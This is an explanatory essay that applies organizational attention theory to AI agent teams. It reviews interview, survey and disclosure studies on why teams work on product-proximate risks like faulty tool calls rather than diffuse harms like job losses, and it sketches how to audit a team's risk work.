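# How organizational attention decides which AI agent risks get worked on, and how to change it

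## How organizations decide what to attend to

An AI agent is a system built on a general AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with limited human supervision. A customer-support agent, for example, may read a complaint, look up the order in a database and issue a refund without a person approving each step. An agent team is the group of engineers, product managers and others who build and run one such product. Many of these teams plan their work in sprints, which are fixed periods of a week or two. Suppose a team notices during a sprint that its support agent sometimes passes the wrong order number to the refund tool. The engineers trace the error, fix it and write a test to keep it from recurring. During the same sprint, nobody discusses the call-centre workers whose jobs the agent may replace.

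A wrong refund from an AI agent is a product-proximate risk, one that shows up as worse performance, lost users, lost clients or legal trouble for the product itself. Job losses from AI agents are a diffuse societal harm because they fall on many people outside the product, and any one product adds only a little to them. Agent teams work on wrong refunds far more than on lost jobs. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* and concluded that downstream societal harms had "few organizational entry points to surface".

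An engineer can care a good deal about unemployment and still spend two weeks on refund errors, because refund errors come up in meetings, tickets and dashboards and unemployment never does. Motive may also play a part, since engineers may not care about unemployment or nobody may pay them to work on it. The attention-based view of the firm generalizes the first explanation. It holds that what a firm does depends on which issues its decision-makers attend to, and that the firm's structure largely determines which issues those are. The management scholar William Ocasio set it out in 1997 to explain corporate strategy, so applying it to agent teams is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

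### Scarce attention

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon argued that people cannot consider every option and pick the best, because they cannot attend to all the possible acts and their consequences. Organizations cope by narrowing what each member has to consider. *Attention and organizations*, a survey of the field by Jonaityte and Warglien, identifies two ways of doing this from Simon's early work. First, decisions higher up set the frame for decisions lower down. For example, once a manager has decided that an AI agent will handle refunds, the engineer only has to work out how. Second, the division of labor gives each person a task small enough to attend to. The drawback is that people perceive selectively. In a 1958 study, Dearborn and Simon found that executives saw the aspects of a situation that related to the tasks and goals of their own departments.

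In a passage quoted in *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), Simon also says that describing an organization requires a list of the decisions each person makes and the influences on each decision. An organization chart shows much less than this. For an agent team, the list would include who rates the severity of a bug, who sets the launch date, and what information each of them has in front of them when they decide.

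Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) reproduces long passages of a 1971 essay in which Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the effort that information requires therefore falls on the reader, and a new computer system or office reduces everyone's load only if it takes in more information than it puts out. On this reasoning, if someone sends an agent team a forty-page report on automation and employment, the report competes for the team's hours with the bug tracker, where the work usually has a deadline.

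Cyert and March, who belonged with Simon to the Carnegie school, added conflict to this account in 1963. The members of an organization want incompatible things, and firms often attend to one goal and then another instead of reconciling them. A firm under pressure both to keep production steady and to satisfy customers may deal with production first and customers later. This lets the firm function despite disagreement, but it also means that a goal everyone sincerely accepts can go permanently unattended.

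### Ocasio's three principles

Simon had treated attention as a matter of both minds and structures. Ocasio thought later theorists had mostly kept one and dropped the other, and tried to rejoin them in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). The paper defines attention as noticing, encoding, interpreting, and focusing time and effort on both issues and answers. Issues are the categories people have for problems, opportunities and threats, and answers are the proposals, routines, projects and procedures they could use in response. Including answers matters because a team can be aware of a problem and have no way to respond to it.

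The model rests on three principles. The simplest, which Ocasio called the focus of attention, is that people act on what they attend to and can attend to only a few issues and answers at once. Routine work partly escapes this limit, as when an experienced driver changes gear without thinking. Similarly, an engineer who has triaged hundreds of bugs can triage the next one with little thought, but an unfamiliar kind of harm takes concentration, which is scarce.

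According to the principle of situated attention, what people attend to depends more on their situation than on what sort of people they are. Ocasio's main evidence comes from field experiments by Cialdini and collaborators on littering in parks and parking garages. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones. They littered even less when a single piece of litter lay on clean ground, or when litter lay in a line along the curb as if someone had swept it there. Seeing another person drop litter in a clean place also made them litter less, which imitation cannot explain. Ocasio accepts the experimenters' explanation that the single piece of litter drew people's attention to the norm against littering, and that the norm affected what they did because they then had it in mind. It is unclear how far these findings about passers-by apply to salaried colleagues who meet every morning.

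The last principle, the structural distribution of attention, explains where the situations come from. A firm's rules, resources and social relationships distribute issues, answers and people across particular meetings, reports and procedures, each with its own focus. Ocasio uses this principle to reinterpret Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions in a large, diversified American company. Managers at the initiating, integrating and corporate stages defined the situation differently and attended to different issues, so the company's decision resulted from a series of partial views.

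### Channels and attention structures

Ocasio calls the concrete, regular places where decision-makers encounter issues "channels". A launch meeting, a dashboard and a bug tracker are all channels. A channel's location, timing and procedure affect which issues come easily to mind. In Ocasio's example, a committee meeting held in a manufacturing plant will tend to bring up production problems, while one held off-site is more likely to produce novel ideas. The meeting's length and agenda also limit how much thought any item can get. An agent team's daily meeting might last fifteen minutes and take place in front of a board of open tickets. That makes it easy to raise a refund error and nearly impossible to raise the future of call-centre work, even if nobody has forbidden the subject.

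The attention structure underlying the channels consists of the rules, positions, resources and relationships that determine which issues reach which people. Ocasio divides it into four parts.

The rules of the game are the mostly unspoken principles about how to interpret events, behave and get ahead. Ocasio's example is Microsoft in the 1990s. Bill Gates believed the company's great challenge was to become the first in its industry to succeed through successive shifts in dominant technology, and IBM's failure to grasp what the personal computer meant served as a warning. Ocasio argues that this rule led Microsoft to put so much effort into the internet after Netscape took an early lead. In a team working on an AI agent, the corresponding rule might be that a good quarter is one in which the agent completes more tasks.

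Players are people with enough influence to direct the attention of others, whether or not they are present when decisions are made. A chief executive does not sit on the board committee that sets executive pay, yet may well shape what the committee considers. A large client can similarly be a player in an agent team's decisions.

Structural positions are the roles that the division of labor creates. People in each role have their own interests and their own sense of what the job is, so a privacy lawyer and an engineer reading the same log will find different problems in it. Resources are the people, technology and money available to the firm. They affect attention because an answer the firm already has the means to carry out looks more legitimate than one it would have to invent. Ocasio therefore expects firms to favor developing what they already do.

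### From an event to a decision

In the refund example, a customer writes in on a Tuesday about a refund for a stranger's order. Much else happens around the product that day, and most of it goes unnoticed. Ocasio, following the organization theorist Karl Weick, holds that decision-makers single out, and partly construct, the environment they respond to. They single out this complaint because the support desk's form has a box for wrong payments. The box gives physical form to an issue, a category that someone once built into the firm's tools and that others can now reuse.

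The form creates a ticket, which goes to the next morning's meeting. By then, the attention structure has already shaped much of how people will treat the issue. The company's rules rank wrong payments as severe, one engineer's position includes the refund tool, and everybody remembers how the largest client reacted last time. The outcome also depends on who attends and how much energy they have left after other meetings. They take up the issue and look for an answer they already have, such as checking the order number before the tool runs. Ocasio calls the result an organizational move, a term that covers both plans and actions. The distinction between plans and actions matters because a firm can adopt a plan and never make the many further moves needed to carry it out.

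The move then becomes part of the environment in which people make later decisions. Because the engineers worked on refund errors, their new test will fail visibly the next time the agent confuses two orders, and somebody will investigate. Ocasio's article covers this loop only briefly, but in an agent team it could explain a good part of the gap between the two kinds of risk, because every risk a team works on becomes easier to see while the others stay as hard to see as before.

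Suppose that on the same Tuesday a client's operations manager mentions on a call that the company will let forty call-centre contracts lapse. A salesperson hears this and probably takes it as good news. The support desk's form has no field for it. If an engineer brought it to the morning meeting, the others would not know what severity to give it or who was responsible for it, and nothing they could deliver by Friday would help. The issue would go unaddressed without anyone deciding that the forty jobs do not matter.

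### Selling issues upward

Employees also influence what their organization attends to, and research on how they do it developed alongside the attention-based view. Issue selling is what employees do to get those with authority to notice an issue and act on it. Dutton and Ashford set out a model of it in 1993, and Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management* quotes their definition: behaviors that aim at "affecting others' attention to and understanding of issues". Their model concerned middle managers two or three levels below the chief executive, and it offered propositions for others to test, not findings. It fits closely with Ocasio's theory, because top managers can attend to few issues, so issues compete, and his 1997 model already includes selling among the ways players affect how a firm values an issue. An engineer who tries to get job losses onto the launch agenda is selling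 an issue, and the attention structure largely determines how hard that will be.

### Later revisions

By 2011 researchers were using the word "attention" for several different things, and in *Attention to Attention* Ocasio drew on neuroscience to sort them into three. Attentional perspective is the top-down outlook that people already have when events occur. Attentional engagement is sustained, deliberate work on a problem, shaped by both that outlook and the events themselves. Attentional selection is the outcome, what people end up attending to. The difference between selection and engagement matters when judging whether a team has taken up a risk. A product manager can type "workforce effects" into a risk register in ten seconds, which is selection of a sort but poor evidence of engagement.

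Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara proposed a larger revision in *Communication and attention dynamics* (2018). They argued that the 1997 model explains well how an existing structure sorts incoming issues, but explains radical changes in a firm's agenda poorly. They attributed this to a habit of treating channels as "pipes and prisms" through which information flows. In their account, communication changes the agenda as well as carrying it, because people who discuss an issue are jointly working out what the issue is. They proposed that researchers study meeting practices (who speaks when, what gets a vote), the vocabularies and rhetorical tactics people use, and how documents and conversations build on one another.

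Vocabulary is the most suggestive of these for agent risks. Ocasio and his co-authors claim that people are less likely to think what they have no word for, not that they are unable to. They cite work on NASA, where the language of managers and engineers shaped their attention and inattention to risk before the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents, and on Intel, where executives began to describe the company as an "industry enabler" and the firm's agenda moved towards platform strategies. An agent team that has the phrase "tool-call error" can categorize such errors, count them and enter them in the tracker, but it may have no such phrase for the forty contracts. However, the article is a research agenda, and its cases are illustrations. New words can follow a change of direction as easily as cause one, and Ocasio and his co-authors say that influence runs both ways.

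More recent work gives structure a still smaller role. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of articles that includes a case study of the telecommunications company Ericsson before and after a large restructuring. Channels there changed from below as well as from above. People revived some that the restructuring had disrupted and combined pieces of old ones into something new. Another article, on American banks between 2002 and 2010, found that banks whose top managers gave focused and consistent attention were better able to break with the status quo when the mortgage crisis came, by reducing their exposure to real-estate loans. Several contributors write about the quality of attention, meaning how stable it is, how rich an understanding it gives, and how well it lines up across people. One argues that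 emotion drives attention and that the theory has largely ignored it.

### What the theory predicts, and what would count against it

The theory implies that replacing an indifferent engineer on an agent team with a worried one should change little if the meetings, forms and roles stay the same. Adding a line to a launch form might change more. A company's attention may also be inconsistent. Ocasio thought a firm could see long-term threats in its strategic plans but only short-term cash flow in its investment process. By the same logic, a company might publish serious research on AI and employment while none of its agent teams ever discusses the subject. Ocasio also expected small differences in a channel's time, place and procedure to have large effects. If so, people who cannot reorganize a company may still be able to change what it attends to by making small changes to its channels.

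The most serious rival explanation is incentives. Teams may fix refund errors because those errors cost money, and the forms and meetings may simply reflect that. Jonaityte and Warglien note that organization scholars have studied incentives surprisingly little and have left the subject to economists such as Holmström and Milgrom, who argued in 1991 that pay directs a worker's attention among tasks as well as motivating effort. Jonaityte and Warglien add that rational calculation and limited attention are equally plausible explanations for some of the evidence, and that separating them would take more research. Ocasio treats incentives as part of the rules of the game. That is reasonable, but it makes the two explanations harder to separate, because evidence that incentives matter then also supports his theory. A cleaner test would take two agent teams with the same pay scheme and similar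 clients, and put a question about employment on the launch form of only one. If both teams went on to discuss and change the same things, the question would have made no difference, which would cast serious doubt on the theory.

Strong effects of personality would also count against the theory's claim that situations matter more than individuals. *The attention-based view* (Brielmaier and Friesl, 2022), a review of 173 articles from leading journals, mentions studies that relate top managers' patterns of attention to narcissism, and studies that relate the attention of chief executives in family firms to their personal, non-economic goals. Such findings suggest that the worried engineer might matter more than Ocasio's principles imply, particularly if the engineer is also a player, but they do not refute the theory.

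The theory may also be impossible to falsify. Its definition of attention includes focusing time and effort, so the claim that firms do what they attend to is close to true by definition. The model also allows for both firms that adapt to change and firms that fail to. Ocasio presented this as an advantage over older theories, but admitted that the mechanisms were general and highly abstract. For a test to be informative, researchers have to describe a team's channels and predict which risks they will favor before looking at what the team did, because an explanation constructed afterwards will nearly always fit.

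Research so far does little to settle these doubts. Brielmaier and Friesl found that it concentrates on whole organizations and overlooks the particular settings where people attend to things, such as a board meeting or an hour in front of a computer. They call the theory a "passe-partout" because scholars pick out the parts they want and leave the rest. They also point out that many results have other possible explanations. For example, when studies find that firms with more diverse top management attend to different issues and perform differently, an earlier shift in the firm's direction could have caused both the diversity and the performance. Ocasio and colleagues note that researchers measure attention mostly through official texts, chiefly letters to shareholders and board minutes. That evidence is about executives, not engineers in a fifteen-minute meeting, so the case for applying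 the theory to agent teams still rests more on plausibility than on direct tests.

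## Finding out which risks an agent team works on

To learn which risks a team works on, an outsider can ask its members, read what the company publishes, or go through the team's records. Researchers have mostly asked members. The June 2026 IBM study by Lee and colleagues is a good place to start because it gets closer to working engineers than letters to shareholders do, and its appendix is detailed enough for readers to check some of its conclusions.

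### How the IBM study worked

Lee and colleagues recruited 35 developers from different IBM product teams. All of them had built AI agents for users and had dealt with the risks of doing so. Customer support and information technology were the most common fields, with seven developers each. In a questionnaire before the interview, the developers described their product and picked the three principles that concerned them most for that product, from a list of eight that included fairness and accountability. Each principle came with a short list of risks from the AI Risk Atlas, a 2025 catalogue, and the developers rated how relevant each risk was to their agent.

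The interviews lasted about an hour. For each of their three principles, the developers recalled the last time their team had discussed a particular risk. The interviewer then gave them five risks, chosen at random from those they had rated relevant, and they ranked them by importance and explained the order. Finally, they chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie diagram, with the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They wrote what the team did to stop each cause and to limit the damage from each consequence. For example, if the risk is that a support agent refunds the wrong order, one cause might be a customer mistyping an order number, which the team might catch by checking that the number belongs to that customer. One consequence might be that a stranger receives the money, so the team might keep a way to reverse the payment.

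The researchers sorted the transcripts into themes and counted how many developers raised each one. Such counts only show what came up in conversation, so a developer who never mentioned a risk may still work on it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build agents for software engineering, likewise notes that silence on a theme in its own figures does not imply disagreement with it.

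### What the developers named and ranked

Nineteen of the 35 developers talked about inaccuracy, which is worse in agents because an early mistake carries over into later steps. Sixteen talked about actions that nobody could explain or trace afterwards, and 14 about agents leaking company secrets or personal information. Ten mentioned attacks on, or damage to, the tools and data the agent uses. Agents that broke their own rules, behavior that nobody could reproduce, and unclear responsibility for an agent's actions each came up in eight interviews. Fewer developers mentioned unauthorized use, or errors and delays that build up across the parts of a system. None of these ten risks is a diffuse societal harm.

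To explain why they ranked a risk high, 14 developers cited the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether users would adopt it, 12 failures after release, 11 regulation, and 9 business goals, including clients' worries. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, took invented answers seriously because they could cost customers heavily. The reasons overlap, since a leak can both worry a client and break the law, so small differences between the counts mean little.

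Developers at IBM tended to rank a risk higher when people did not yet understand how to mitigate it, and lower when the fix looked easy. One gave priority to leaks of proprietary data because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways and the remedies are still unclear. This pattern fits poorly with Ocasio's theory, since he expected firms to favor issues for which they already have an answer. The evidence for it is thin, however. Nine developers discussed how hard a risk was to mitigate, and Lee and colleagues quote only one in support. The developers were also ranking how important the risks were, and a team can rank an unsolved problem first but still spend the week on problems it knows how to solve.

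Twenty-two developers said that the extra engineering safeguards required, including upkeep after release, held back their work on risks. Fifteen described risks they thought were someone else's responsibility, often because another team had built the component. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent less capable or less flexible, and ten said that risk work competed with business priorities. These obstacles can affect work on wrong tool calls as well as work on job losses, so they cannot explain on their own why teams neglect one more than the other.

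The bow-tie diagrams come closest to a record of actual work. Fifteen developers had made their agent more predictable, for example by giving it a fixed workflow. Fourteen had added checks on its actions, 11 filtered the data going in or out, and 9 limited what data or tools it could reach. None of the controls Lee and colleagues describe concerns employment. However, the developers chose which risk to draw, and they may well have chosen one for which they had many controls to show.

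### Whether job losses had a chance

The developers could rank only risks from the researchers' list, which is in the appendix and includes the impact of AI agents on jobs under the principle of human, social and environmental wellbeing. A developer could receive that risk only after picking wellbeing as one of three principles, and three of the 35 did so. The random draw then gave it to one developer, who built a customer-support agent and ranked the jobs risk fourth of five, above the agent's impact on the environment. One person's ranking is far too little to support a general conclusion about how developers weigh job losses against other risks.

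The choice of principles is better evidence because everyone could choose any of the eight. The choices listed in the appendix add up to the following totals.

| Principle | Developers who chose it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Performance and testing | 24 |
| Transparency and explainability | 20 |
| Reliability and safety | 19 |
| Privacy protection and security | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 3 |
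| Fairness | 2 |
| Human-centered values | 2 |

If the developers had chosen at random, each principle would have received about 13 choices. Wellbeing, fairness and human-centered values received seven in total, each from a different person. The gap is too large to be due to chance.

The wording of the task probably widened it. Developers picked the principles that most concerned them for their product, then ranked risks by "importance for this particular AI agent". A developer could believe unemployment is AI's most serious effect and still leave it out, because any one agent adds only a little to it. Social risks that reached the ranking did not always come last. One developer of a healthcare agent ranked its effect on human agency (people's ability to think and choose for themselves) above four other risks.

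The sample is also limited because all 35 developers worked at IBM, whose clients may push it to work on different risks than the users of a consumer chatbot would. Lee and colleagues also recruited people who had already worked on risks, and think this may have made the sample more aware of risk than usual. If so, neglect elsewhere could be worse. But people who work on product risks may also have learned to think of risk as a product matter, in which case other developers might name social harms more often.

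The researchers also did not assess how well IBM's AI Ethics Board and company-wide AI governance tools covered agents. They did not go through the meetings, trackers and review forms to see which harms could be raised there, so their remark that societal harms had few entry points is a plausible reading of the interviews. They designed the study around the Security and Privacy Acceptance Framework, which explains what people do by their awareness of a harm, their motivation to act and their ability to do so. That framework starts from the individual, unlike the attention-based view, so explaining the IBM results by attention structures is an interpretation. The interviews fit an explanation by motive about as well.

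### Two meanings of privacy

Lee and colleagues' own data cast doubt on their decision to list end-user privacy, along with job displacement, among the risks that developers considered late or little. Fourteen developers raised leaks of sensitive information, and 18 chose privacy and security as a principle. The appendix lists each developer's five risks in what appears to be ranked order. The clearest evidence of a high priority there is for the risk of an agent sharing confidential information with users or other tools, which is on 16 of the lists and first on 13 of them.

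The most likely explanation is that "privacy" covers both data leaks and data collection. If the refund agent shows one customer another customer's address, somebody complains, the client is angry and a lawyer may get involved. Such leaks are product-proximate risks, and the developers at IBM clearly took them seriously. But if the agent keeps a growing record of every customer's complaints, and nobody has decided what the record is for, the agent is working as designed and nobody files a ticket. When Lee and colleagues discuss privacy as a blind spot, they mean agents that need people's interaction logs and personal data to act for them. They also cite a survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries, who put privacy and the availability of jobs among their main concerns about AI. Anyone checking a team's work on privacy should therefore ask about leaks and data collection separately, or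 the work on leaks will hide the lack of work on collection.

### Beyond IBM

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order of concerns among agent builders. The researchers surveyed people working on 86 agents in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Asked for their top priority in development, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The interviewed teams also put quality and correctness ahead of security. In the survey, 72% said they built the agent partly to reduce hours of human work. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events for agent developers, and two of the researchers work at IBM, so the survey adds to the evidence but doesn't make it representative.

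*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reports six challenges, from unreliable evaluation to poor measures of productivity. One concerns trade-offs over safety, and none is a diffuse societal harm. People asked about the challenges of building something will naturally talk about building it, so this is only weak evidence of which risks teams work on.

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. "Responsible AI" covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work less priority than other AI development. Papers from both 2019 and 2025 report this, even though awareness grew in between and more companies created specialist roles. For example, 26 practitioners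 whom one researcher interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought that people had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

The 120 studies share a weakness in method. Of the 161 studies reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Many of the people interviewed do responsible-AI work themselves, and most specialists in any company would say that their specialty is short of staff and time. They may be right, and the consistency of their answer across companies and years is some evidence for it, but repeating a method does not remove its bias. The review's figures also need some care, because Deng and colleagues write in one passage that about 80% of the studies include American participants and in another that 38% do.

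The review also shows that "responsible AI" is too broad a category for judging whether any one risk is neglected. Four of the studies compared practitioners' concerns. Privacy came first in all four, which Deng and colleagues link to the strength of privacy law, but their rankings differ after that. In a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, AI practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness ahead of performance. At IBM, two of 35 developers chose fairness and 24 chose performance and testing. The studies sampled different people and asked different questions. People may answer differently when asked about values in general than when asked about the product they have to ship, and only the question about the product bears much on how they spend their week.

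### Counting what companies publish

Publications offer a check that does not depend on anyone's memory or candor, but they are indirect evidence about agent teams because most come from research groups and communications staff.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky settings and with harms from products in use, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". About 4% of the companies' papers matched, against 6% of the universities'. Both percentages are shares of each group's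 generative AI papers, not just its safety research.

None of the search's eight keyword groups covers employment. "Hiring" is included, but in a group on commercial uses that also includes advertising. A paper on AI and unemployment would match only by chance, so the 4% figure doesn't measure how much the companies study job losses. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, which describe how labs tested a model and contain a good deal of safety work.

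Such counts depend heavily on definitions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists 80 papers on safe AI development that leading AI companies published between January 2022 and July 2024. Strauss and colleagues found 383 by companies, over a longer period and with a definition that includes research on products already in use. Neither total includes unpublished work. A company may keep results back because rivals could use them, or because nobody wants to write them up. Strauss and colleagues found that published papers declined somewhat between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. It is impossible to tell from the count alone whether companies did less research or kept more of it secret.

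A newer count, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison favors the outsiders, because the researchers found outside sources by searching for evaluations of these subjects, while they counted developers' reports even if they had none. The trend within companies is more telling, because many developers reported less on subjects they had already shown they could report on. Their reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and their reporting on bias also declined.

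Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organizations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", which is close to what the IBM developers said about ranking risks. On labor, the count covers the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content, which appear in about 8% of developers' reports. It excludes AI's effects on everyone else's employment because those depend on how people use a model. Researchers who measure which risks companies neglect thus often leave job losses out of their measures, usually for good methodological reasons, so the evidence that companies neglect job losses is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

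*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents disclose. It covers eight kinds of safety information for each agent, and nothing was public for 135 of the 240 items. For 25 of the agents, the developers disclose no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents have their own system card, although a model can behave differently once it has tools and memory.

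An empty entry in the index means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. The team may still have done the work, so the index isn't a reliable list of what teams have failed to do. For example, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way for users to stop IBM's watsonx agents, but some IBM developers told Lee and colleagues that they had built in time limits or steps that wait for human approval. The two sources may concern different products.

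### Measuring attention by counting words

Management researchers often measure attention by counting words in company texts. For *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 480 responsible AI terms from 155 academic sources and 527 descriptions of company projects. They then searched for these terms in transcripts of earnings calls, where executives present results to investors and answer questions. The calls covered 2011 to 2021 and came from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. In their main measure, they counted a company as paying attention to responsible AI in a given year if it mentioned even one term, which was true of 36% of the yearly observations. These companies tended to apply for more patents the following year, and later patents cited theirs more often.

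The method applies the same measure to hundreds of companies over 11 years, which no set of interviews could do. Nobody can revise the transcripts afterwards to look better. Because the calls have dates, researchers can check whether the talk came before the outcome they want to explain. Counting how often the terms appear, as Xiong and colleagues also did, gives some idea of emphasis.

But the measure shows what top managers say to investors, which may differ from what their engineers work on. An executive who once assures an analyst that the company uses AI responsibly has briefly selected the issue, in Ocasio's sense, even if no engineer has spent time on it. The dictionary also reflects the vocabulary of academics and corporate project descriptions. An executive who says that the company will need fewer call-centre staff next year is describing a societal effect of AI in plain words,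 and could easily score nothing. The link with patents is not evidence that agent teams work on the subject, because a company can be inventive and attentive to investors while those teams ignore it.

Word counts would be more informative about a team if they came from its tickets and meeting minutes. They would still miss work that people describe in other terms, so reading the records is better than only counting words.

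### Auditing one team

Someone inside the company can compare what a team says it worries about with how it spends its time. Suppose the team that builds the refund agent has ten people and works in two-week sprints, which gives it 100 person-days per sprint (all figures here are invented). The team spends 70 of those days on new features and ordinary maintenance, and 30 on risk. It also keeps a risk register, a list of 12 risks it has agreed to watch.

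| Kind of risk | Entries in the register | Person-days | Share of risk days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task errors, such as wrong refunds | 5 | 18 | 60% |
| Leaks and misuse (access controls) | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| Untraceable actions (logging) | 1 | 4 | 13% |
| Societal harms, such as job losses | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 12 | 30 | 100% |

Societal harms make up a third of the register but received none of the team's 30 days. An even split across the entries would have given them ten days, though that is a poor target because some risks need more work than others and some belong with another department. The proportions in the register are also partly arbitrary. Splitting the five entries on task errors into ten would lower the societal share from 33% to 24% without any change in the team's concerns. The zero in the third column is the figure to investigate, because it does not depend on how the entries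 are divided.

The risk register is the easiest record to get and probably the most misleading. Teams often fill one in from a company template or before a review, so it may list risks that nobody is working on. It can also omit risks the team does work on, because engineers who fix refund errors every day may see no need to list them.

The ticket tracker shows the tasks people opened and closed, with dates and names. Counting tickets overstates work that comes in small pieces. Twenty tickets for wrong refunds may take less time than one for redesigning permissions, so the auditor should estimate the days spent instead. The tracker also omits whatever people settled by talking. Changes to the code and its tests are harder to fake and show what the team built, but serious work on a societal harm may produce no code. It might lead to a slower rollout or a conversation with the client about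 retraining staff.

Time sheets can mislead because people often fill them in from memory at the end of the week, using whatever categories the form offers. If the form has no category for societal harms, the total will be zero even if people worked on them. Some work also serves several purposes. For example, logs that an engineer adds to find bugs faster may also help a customer challenge a refused refund. The auditor can divide the time spent on such work between the categories, or calculate the totals twice, assigning the time to a different category each time, and report both results.

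Agendas and minutes show which risks reached a meeting. They leave out remarks the note-taker thought unimportant, and an item that took thirty seconds can look the same as one that took half an hour. Launch records are the best evidence of whether a risk changed a decision, because they may show that the team delayed a release or dropped a feature. But launches are rare, and their records omit harmful features that the team quietly decided against months earlier.

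Each record has gaps, so the useful findings are the places where the records differ. The auditor should define the categories before opening any of the records, because it is tempting to define them afterwards in a way that makes the team look good or bad. It also helps if two people sort the same batch of tickets separately and then discuss the ones they sorted differently. One sprint is too short to audit because it would usually miss a risk that the team reviews every quarter. Three or four months would be safer, preferably including a launch.

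After that, interviews are more useful than at the start, because the auditor can ask about particular gaps. Suppose the product manager says she spent two days of the sprint talking with the client about the call-centre contracts and recorded none of it. Risk work then comes to 32 days, with 6% of it on societal harms. The auditor now knows that someone has given the issue some attention, but it still doesn't appear in the team's records, and that attention would probably end if she left.

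The last step is to follow one societal entry through all the records. The auditor should find out who added it to the register, when a meeting last discussed it, and whether anyone did anything differently as a result. If it came from a template and nobody has opened it since, it is an example of what organization scholars call decoupling, where a policy, role or review exists on paper but does not change decisions. But the team may have discussed job losses properly and concluded that the company's workforce office was better placed to deal with them. Zero days would then be a reasonable figure for the team, provided that somebody in the workforce office knows about the refund agent, which the auditor should confirm by calling the office.

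## Working out why a risk is left aside

Suppose the auditor calls the workforce office and nobody there has heard of the refund agent. Neither the agent team nor anyone else in the company has spent time on job losses. The remedy depends on the reason. If the harm doesn't show up in the data people look at, putting someone in charge of it will achieve little until they get different data. More data won't help much if everybody can already see the harm but the company loses nothing by it.

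### Harms too large or too slow to see

Most research on attention attributes missed issues to something in the organization, such as poor channels or distracted managers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bansal, Kim and Wood (2018) argue that the scale of the issue matters too. Earlier scholars had defined an issue as something an organization's members recognize as having consequences for it, which makes it hard to discuss an issue that nobody has noticed. Bansal and her co-authors define an issue by its consequences for the organization, whether or not anyone there recognizes them.

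An organization's attention can be described by its grain, the smallest unit it measures, and its extent, the whole span it measures across. A metre stick marked in millimetres works for a chair, but its grain is too coarse for a microchip and its extent is too narrow for a farm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many analysts used too coarse a grain. They watched national figures such as house prices, which hid the worsening quality of individual loans. With climate change, insurers used too narrow an extent. They priced risk property by property on contracts of about a year, and over so short a span a bad storm season looks like bad luck. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, model losses worldwide over long periods and responded much earlier.

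An agent team can make either mistake. If one customer in twenty writes in a second language and the agent fails all of those customers and no others, the team can still report a 95% success rate. Job losses are more likely to exceed the extent. Suppose the refund agent has 50 clients, each with 200 call-centre workers (these figures are invented). In an ordinary year, 60 workers leave each client. With the agent in place, each client leaves eight of those 60 posts unfilled. That is about a third of a post per client in a two-week sprint, which nobody would notice, but it comes to 400 jobs a year across all the clients.

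To check for this, the auditor can write down the smallest unit and the longest period on each dashboard the team uses, and ask whether any number would change if the harm doubled. If none would, the auditor can add up the harm across clients and years and show people the total. If the total surprises them, that suggests scale was at least part of the problem. If they already knew roughly what it was, the reason is something else.

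Measuring everything finely over a wide span doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to read the results. Bansal and colleagues cite a study of 135 multinational companies in which performance rose as headquarters gave more attention to foreign markets, but fell once that attention passed a certain point.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate their theory with examples but do not test it on data. The reinsurers are an awkward example, because they pay for the largest losses and so had a financial reason to look further ahead. Because Bansal and colleagues define issues by their consequences for the organization, the theory strictly covers only harms that eventually reach the company, and unemployment among a client's former staff may never do so. The point about grain and extent still seems to apply, because a team can't see the loss of 400 jobs in a two-week window, whether or not that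 loss affects the company.

### Goals whose turn never comes

Alternatively, the team may accept that job losses matter and intend to deal with them later. Cyert and March observed that firms attend to conflicting goals one after another, and in their theory a firm usually turns to a goal when results fall short of a target. A refund agent has a target for accuracy, and the team hears about it when the agent misses. Few agent teams have a target for employment, so most teams will never see a shortfall that prompts them to turn to job losses.

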